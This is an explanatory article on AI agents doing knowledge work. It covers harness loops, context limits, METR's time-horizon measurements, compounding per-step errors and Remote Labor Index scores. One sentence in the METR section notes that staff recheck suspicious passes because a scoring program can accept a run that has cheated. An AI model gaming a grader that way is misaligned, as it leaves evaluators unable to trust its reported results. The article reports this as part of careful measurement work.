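# AI agents and knowledge work: how reliable they are and whether they can replace workers

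## What is an AI agent, and what would replacing knowledge work require?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to software tools. The model, a program that takes in text and produces text, picks an action such as opening a file or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model picks no further action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells agents, as do Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

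Knowledge work is paid work that produces information, such as a budget, a contract, a piece of code, or an answer to a customer's complaint. Most of it happens on a computer, so an agent with the right tools can in principle access it. It is harder to say whether agents can replace the people who do it, partly because "replace" can mean several things, and people often use evidence for one meaning to argue for another.

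### One report, step by step

Suppose that on December 1 a sales manager asks an agent to prepare the November sales report in the same format as October's, leaving out transfers between the company's own branches.

The harness is the software between the manager and the model. It supplies the model with tools, memory, instructions, checks and limits. It combines standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on which actions need permission, and the manager's request into one long text called a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes what happens next in Codex, the company's coding agent. The same steps apply to a sales report.

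The model processes the prompt and writes either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first output is probably a tool call to list the files in the shared sales folder. The harness runs it, adds the list to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. October's report is on the list, so the next tool call opens it. The model then queries the customer database and writes a few lines of code to total the orders by region. Suppose the total for the north is double October's. The model may request the underlying orders, find that they include branch transfers, and write a corrected query, or it may carry on without checking. After a few dozen rounds, it saves a spreadsheet and a set of slides, then writes a message with no tool call, saying that the November report is ready.

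That message ends the loop and, as Bolin describes it, signals that the turn is over and control returns to the user. The run stops because the model has produced a certain kind of output, which could look the same if the northern figures were still wrong. A harness can add its own checks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a programmer can block Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from finishing until the software's tests pass. Code often comes with such tests, but a sales report has fewer. A script can confirm that the regions add up to the total, but it takes someone who knows the business to judge whether the explanation for a bad month is right.

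Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly available AI models, explains that a model on its own has no loop and no memory between calls. The model can only request a tool call, which the harness then has to execute. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently. The glossary also notes that the vocabulary is unsettled. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, while others use either word for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is enough for judging finished work, since the manager sees only the combined effect of the model and everything around it.

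Because the model retains nothing between calls, every prompt has to include all the information it needs about November. The context window limits how much text the model can process at once, including its own output. This limit is measured in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. The largest Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. That is often enough for a sales report, but every tool result makes the prompt longer, and one careless query that returns every order line for the year could fill the window.

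Length also costs money, because the harness sends the earlier material to the model again at every round. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, the fortieth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about 4.1 million tokens in total. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Bolin explains that the system can avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing its earlier work, as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

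Anthropic also reports that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window rises. When the window is nearly full, Codex and Claude Code both replace the earlier part of the run with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In the sales report example, the agent might lose the instruction about branch transfers.

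Another way to keep the window clear is to give parts of the work to other agents. The main agent, acting as orchestrator, might start a sub-agent for each sales region. Each sub-agent works through its region's orders in its own context window and passes back only a summary. Anthropic says these summaries are usually 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, even when the sub-agent has used tens of thousands. The orchestrator builds the report from the summaries and never has the order lines in its own window, so a week of missing orders in the south will probably go unnoticed unless the sub-agent mentions it.

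The deliverable is the finished work the manager receives, in this case the spreadsheet and the slides, but not the closing chat message. Anthropic's *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026) contrasts producing a deliverable with using an ordinary chat assistant, which answers a question and leaves the user to turn the answer into a document.

An agent's actions need more care when they can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can reverse the change, but Anthropic notes that it can't do this for actions on outside systems. If the agent emails the report to the whole sales force, for example, the user can't take it back. Harnesses therefore let the user choose which actions require approval, so whether an agent worked "without help" depends partly on that setting.

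Some products sold as agents do not work like this. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the steps, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance and the model fills in some of them. A company whose report never changes might well be better off with a workflow in which a script runs the same query every month and the model writes only the commentary. Anthropic advises using the simplest arrangement that does the job, since agents cost more and their errors can compound from one step to the next. An agent is worth the extra cost when nobody can list the steps beforehand, for instance when the northern figures have doubled and somebody has to find out why.

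### What is on sale in late 2026

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code read a software project, edit its files, and run commands and tests. These abilities are also useful for other tasks, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet, and the agents are now used by many people who aren't programmers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that more than five million people used Codex each week, and that more than a million people used it for work outside software development.

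Desktop and browser agents click and type to operate programs made for people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the things its model can handle this way. For the sales report, an agent would need to do this if one region kept its figures in an old program that couldn't be accessed otherwise. Anthropic's Claude Cowork has its own browser, and Anthropic advertises in *Claude Cowork* that it can also run scheduled tasks unattended while the user's laptop is closed.

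Office assistants connect to a company's email, calendars and shared files and return documents, spreadsheets and slides. The sales report is the kind of task they are built for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026 and suggested a month-end budget comparison as a first task. A month earlier, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) promised "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation". At launch, Copilot Cowork ran on Anthropic's models inside Microsoft's harness, so a product's name doesn't always identify the model.

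Customer-service agents talk with customers, look up their order history, and can issue a refund or update a support ticket. In December 2024, *Building effective agents* described companies that charged for such agents only when the agent resolved the customer's problem.

These categories overlap more each month. ChatGPT Work, for example, combines Codex's technology with a browser and control of the desktop. How sellers charge is perhaps more revealing. Microsoft prices a Copilot Cowork task by model use, retrieval of company information, tool calls, and running time. None of these depends on the quality of the result, so the customer pays even when a run fails. When a customer-service company charges per resolution, it bears the cost of failed runs instead. A seller will only offer those terms if its agent succeeds often enough and both sides can agree on what counts as success, which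 is much easier for a refund than for a sales report.

### Tasks, jobs and the number of people employed

Finishing the November report is only one task in the job of the analyst who used to write it. Most of a job does not arrive as a clear written request. Regional managers send their figures late, and the analyst has to chase them. Someone in finance changes what counts as a new customer, and the analyst has to work out which of last year's charts no longer make sense. What the analyst learns in one task also helps with others. For example, a phone call might help them spot a wrong number in the report two weeks later.

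In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) apply this distinction to three sets of test tasks that resemble paid professional work. Each task is a single fixed prompt, without the back-and-forth in which a client works out what they want, and is detached from any company's policies, processes or strategy. They conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can do these professions from end to end. They expect people to spend less of the day carrying out tasks and more of it planning, delegating and checking. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote in February 2026, but their argument is about what the tests contain, so higher scores on the same tests don't undermine it.

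Developers are plainly working on agents that can cope with the untidy parts of a job. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, as a good analyst would if "sales" could mean either orders taken or invoices paid. For teams, OpenAI offers shared agents that follow a group's procedures and ask for approval when they need it. Its own sales staff use one to assemble call notes, assess new leads and draft follow-up emails. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents for "ongoing responsibilities", which sounds more like a job than a task. These are sellers' descriptions, though, and a launch announcement can't show how well an agent handles a responsibility over six months.

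The number of people employed is another separate question. Suppose agents take over 30% of the hours worked by a company's ten analysts, and nobody needs to check the results. No agent does anyone's whole job, but seven people could now produce what ten did. The company might let three go, or it might keep all ten and ask for weekly reports instead of monthly ones. The outcome depends on how much more analysis the company wants once analysis is cheaper, what else the analysts could do, and how hard it is to dismiss them. Even a careful evaluation of the agent doesn't measure these factors.

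Displacement means that employers use less human labour for a kind of work because machines do it instead. It is hard to show that machines caused the fall, since companies also cut staff when sales drop or borrowing becomes more expensive.

Companies that sell AI agents mostly report their effects on tasks. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work cut month-end closing and forecasting in its own finance department from days to hours, and that the team now spends more time explaining the forecast and advising the company's leaders. If this is accurate, it is a large gain, but OpenAI doesn't mention needing fewer people. Microsoft says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Copilot Cowork by June 2026. That figure doesn't show how many hours of work Copilot Cowork took over.

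### Three tests of maturity

An employer could sensibly hand a kind of work over to agents only if their work were acceptable nearly every time and cost less than human work, including the cost of checking it. The same tests apply to a task and to a whole job, although a job is far harder to test.

The person who has to use a deliverable decides whether it is acceptable. The November report is acceptable if the manager would forward it as it stands. A wrong total for the north can make the report unacceptable even if the other 19 figures are correct, because the board may act on that total. Researchers often approximate this judgement by asking experts whether the agent's output is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham think this comparison is sensible, but they point out that little is known about whether the experts judge as a paying customer would or grade on surface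 polish.

A single good report, like any demonstration, shows only that an agent can do the work. Establishing that it does so consistently takes repeated runs. If each monthly report has a 90% chance of being acceptable, independent of the other months, the chance of a full year without a bad report is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. At 99% a month, it is about 89%. How close to perfect an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a bad report would do and whether anyone would notice it in time.

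Sellers' price lists are a poor guide to an agent's total cost. The agent may be cheap to run, but someone still has to check its work. If the analyst needed six hours to write the report and now needs five to check the agent's version, the company saves one hour of the analyst's pay, minus the price of running the agent. Microsoft expects that price to keep falling as models get cheaper, but the checking time will fall only if the agent becomes reliable enough for the analyst to check less.

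## How long a task can an agent finish by itself?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then works out the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. The best agents' time horizon rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. However, most of the tasks are software work that a program can check, and an employer would usually want an agent to succeed much more than half the time.

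### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Next, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, explains that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

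The people METR times are skilled but new to the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. For example, an analyst who wrote October's sales report would finish November's sooner than a newcomer, so an agent with a six-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that analyst does in six hours.

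METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it on every task, typically six to eight times. Each run either passes or fails, and staff recheck suspicious passes, since a scoring program can accept a run that has cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The formula that METR uses can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

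where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fit chooses for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an agent with h of two hours and β of 1, that comes to 30 minutes, and the chance of success on a four-hour task is 33%. To get an interval around each estimate, METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and runs.

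A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also differs widely between tasks of similar length. When METR tested GPT-5, it put the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

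### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizons.

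Early in 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates on these tasks. The first four rows predate a statistical correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
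| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between the two versions, although the model was the same. Most of the increase came from the change in tasks, and the rest from chance and new software for running the tests. The doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the speed of progress on the chart depends partly on which tasks are included.

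On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger revision, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new collection includes tasks far longer than any before, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month pace.

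The figures are reasonably consistent. If task length started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in August. But "about a working week" is a round number, and the intervals in the table are too wide to treat it as precise.

The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

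Equal multiples on the chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' results and compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty for agents hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early gains after GPT-4, which could handle tasks of a few minutes, were therefore easier than the later ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the trend is exponential.

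### Why the longest estimates are so uncertain

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 few were left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, so there was hardly any data to limit how high the estimate could go, and the interval reached 66 hours.

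When an agent occasionally fails at trivial tasks, the curve fitted to its results becomes shallower, which raises its estimated success rate on long tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours.

Because so few tasks cover the top of the range, a handful of them can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the collection is public. Excluding those tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found the high scores legitimate.

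The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. According to its own analysis, such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of four. Tasks whose length METR overestimated are more likely to be counted among the longest, so that group probably includes many of them. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is unsure how much weight to give that range.

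In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. TH2's longer tasks are meant to raise that limit. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive, since each attempt at a 40-hour task costs a week of an expert's pay.

METR has also had to rely on other evidence. In September 2026, it judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the company's earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). It based this judgement mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information that Anthropic supplied.

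Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether week-long tasks are single tasks at all. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually breaks into parts that different people can do. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that is dependable for 80 hours might be able to keep going on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough could take two months. METR already does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

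### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's main tasks are limited to work that a program can score. A program can check whether code runs correctly but not whether it was worth writing. The November update added some AI research tasks that involve this second kind of judgment.

In one task, agents designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which drew on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks from an unusual line of work, and most people would also find it hard to design a test that METR would want to use. The results aren't a good measure of judgement in accounting or law. Still, they contrast strikingly with the week-long software tasks that the same generation of models was finishing.

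A likely reason for the weak results on open-ended tasks is the way companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, works best when software can check success quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that these results were no surprise, and that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

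METR had seen milder versions of the same gap before. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) points out that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's data. On freelance projects, the length of the work doesn't predict whether an agent will fail.

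### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, observes that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle more with stringing many steps together. It offers this as a reason why a task's length is a useful measure of its difficulty.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. The probability of finishing n steps correctly is then q^n. At 99% per step, the agent would complete a 20-step task correctly 82% of the time, a 40-step sales report 67% of the time, and a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete the 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time.

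The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step reliability valuable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, which rises to 138 steps at 99.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete with the same odds, so horizons can grow quickly while individual steps look only slightly better.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this pattern in 10,664 runs of artificial tasks with an adjustable number of steps. Success rates fell geometrically as the tasks got longer, roughly as q^n predicts. How fast they fell depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. They fell fastest on a set of cipher tasks in which one misapplied edit spoils everything after it, even if the model reasons well from then on. Office tasks can have the same structure. Unlike a clumsy sentence on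 the last slide, a wrong database query at the start of the sales report corrupts every chart built on it.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a formula for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. The chance of still being on course then shrinks by a constant proportion each minute, just as a radioactive substance decays. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

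p(t) = 2^(-t/T50)

The 50% horizon is thus a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at 16 hours has a 25% chance at 32. The formula also gives the task length for any reliability an employer wants. The same agent reaches 80% on tasks of about 5 hours, 90% on tasks of about 2 hours 26 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

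Ord called the evidence only suggestive and didn't claim that the rate was precisely constant. Under his formula, an agent's 80% horizon should always be about a third of its 50% horizon. The table compares that prediction with METR's estimates. The 2025 figures for GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relayed METR's results. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's later reanalysis.

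| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's formula | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

Ord's formula overestimates the 80% horizon in each case, and for Opus 4.6 it does so by a factor of more than three. Some of that gap arises because occasional failures on easy tasks make METR's curve too shallow. METR's corrections for noisy task lengths bring Opus 4.6's two horizons closer together, with a 50% horizon of about 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 16 minutes. That 80% horizon is still half of what the formula predicts, so assuming a constant failure rate probably overstates how long agents can work at high reliability.

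### Mistakes that agents repair

Agents can correct some of their mistakes, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. For example, an agent can run a test, see that it fails and fix the code. METR's researchers compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information.

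An agent that repairs its own errors can be much more likely to finish a task. If it errs on 5% of steps but fixes four in five of those errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Ord's formula can still hold, because a steady rate of repair produces a lower constant failure rate. The formula fails if the risk changes during the task. The risk might fall if most fatal mistakes come early, such as misreading the request, or rise as the context window fills up and the model recalls earlier material less accurately.

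Later analyses suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with an extra parameter κ that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it declines. He found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then abandoned the constant rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates do decline. Hamilton's values for the models imply that their 80% horizons are 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, a range that includes the four-to-sixfold gap METR found in 2025.

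*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that differences between tasks can also make the failure rate fall over time, so a falling rate doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest, with a constant failure rate in each group. Across all tasks, it would succeed 73% of the time at one hour and 45% at four hours, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give 28% at four. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks of similar length and never solved another third, which suggests that such differences are large.

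Which explanation is right matters to an employer. If agents become less likely to fail as a run proceeds, the employer can trust a run more once it has gone well for hours. If tasks simply differ, it is more useful to learn which kinds of work the agent can do and assign it only those. Success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show which explanation is right, and they barely distinguish between the curves. In METR's own comparison, Hamilton's type of curve predicted unseen results about as well as the standard one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential and logistic curves on a set of mathematical programming problems and likewise found that the two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order.

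The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with κ at 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For now, an employer who needs an agent to get 99 out of 100 sales reports right has to test it on that task.

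## How much finished work would a client or employer accept?

A program scores the results of most METR tasks, whereas a client looks at the work and decides whether to pay for it. Two research projects try to reproduce that decision by having people grade whole deliverables. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, the best agent's work was acceptable on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on tasks from its own office, and no agent met its standard for employees on any task. But Epoch had already handed over part of a simpler job, making basic charts.

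### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much real freelance work agents can do from start to finish. The researchers built the index at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files, and the deliverable that a professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes one project in detail. A client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent gets the brief, a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications, and must return finished files.

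To collect the projects, the researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace. They excluded physical work, such as local photography; work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking; and work that is hard to inspect through a web browser, such as writing software that runs on a company's servers. They posted a job in each of the remaining 43 categories and hired 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site and sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers discarded more than half of the 550 samples, including those that required human interaction, and added some less common work from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories.

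The freelancers reported that the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs and more than twice as long as projects in earlier tests of the same kind.

How the researchers collected the projects affects how hard they are. Freelancers probably chose to sell samples they were proud of, so an agent may be competing with better-than-average work. But the freelancers also supplied briefs with enough information to finish the job, so the agent doesn't need the usual back-and-forth with a client, though it also can't ask questions.

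### What counts as acceptable

The researchers first tried grading each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement. Trained evaluators read the brief, study the professional's deliverable, and examine the agent's files until they are confident enough to choose one of three grades:

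1. The agent's work is clearly worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale AI's page of scores, three evaluators grade the work independently and the majority decides.

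The scale treats "as good as the professional's" and "acceptable to a client" as the same thing, but they can differ. The automation rate could miss some work that people would buy, since a client with a small budget might gladly take a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price. It could also include some work that they would regret buying, because evaluators have a fixed time for each project and never have to use the result. A client who sends a floor plan to a builder may discover a wrong dimension that an evaluator overlooked.

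Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because nearly all of the agents' work was unacceptable when they measured it. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on borderline work matters much more now that agents produce more of it.

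### From six accepted projects to 99

The top agent at launch was Manus, a general-purpose commercial agent. The table shows how much scores have risen since. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November figures, which Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Score published | Automation rate | Accepted projects out of 240 |
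|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | first half of 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

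*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported an initial score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 of the missing ones. Both figures correspond to 35 accepted projects. The revised score of 15.8% equals 38 out of 240, so the evaluators seem to have graded the missing projects later and accepted three of them.

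Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 21%, and Fable 5.2's between 35% and 48%. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the overall rise is far too large to be chance. The top score grew more than sixteenfold in just over a year, doubling about every three months. That score can double at most once more, to 83%.

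The rise reflects more generous test conditions as well as better models. The spending limit per project went from $30 at launch to $50 for the July results, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The $150 limit is not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also ran the models in Claude Code or Codex on a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work before submission.

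Fable 5's ring design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center also showed Fable 5's work on an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and on a floor plan with images of a redesigned bathroom. The newer models' animations were smoother and better synchronised with the voiceover, and their floor plans were more accurate. But the Center judged that none of Fable 5's three deliverables would pass as finished work.

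### Mostly design and media work

Earlier tests of agents concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues wanted the index to resemble the freelance market, where those activities make up a much smaller share, so design and media are a large part of the sample. The Center for AI Safety's list of the main kinds of project puts 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio ahead of data analysis and web applications.

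These projects often require an agent to operate graphical software and to notice when something looks or sounds wrong, which an analyst preparing a sales report rarely has to do. The first agents to succeed on the index mainly completed work that suited their tools. Scale Labs mentions creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, making logos and advertising images, writing reports and retrieving data.

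An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3% of office work. The share could be higher in an office where most of the work is code and text, or lower in one where most of it depends on talking to people. Companies also tend to keep work that depends on inside knowledge for their own staff, so freelance projects include little of it.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, although half cost $200 or less and the most expensive cost over $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues define a separate measure, the total price of the projects an agent completes. As a share of the $143,991 total for all projects, it could be well above or below the automation rate.

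Outsiders can't easily check the grading. The developers keep 230 of the projects private so that models can't train on them, and Epoch AI rates the index "Not enough info" in its benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*.

### Why an automated judge was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an automated judge. The judge was an agent that opened and inspected both deliverables, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned the judge on four earlier agents, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3% of their work, as human graders had. The Center then applied the judge to two newer models.

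| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

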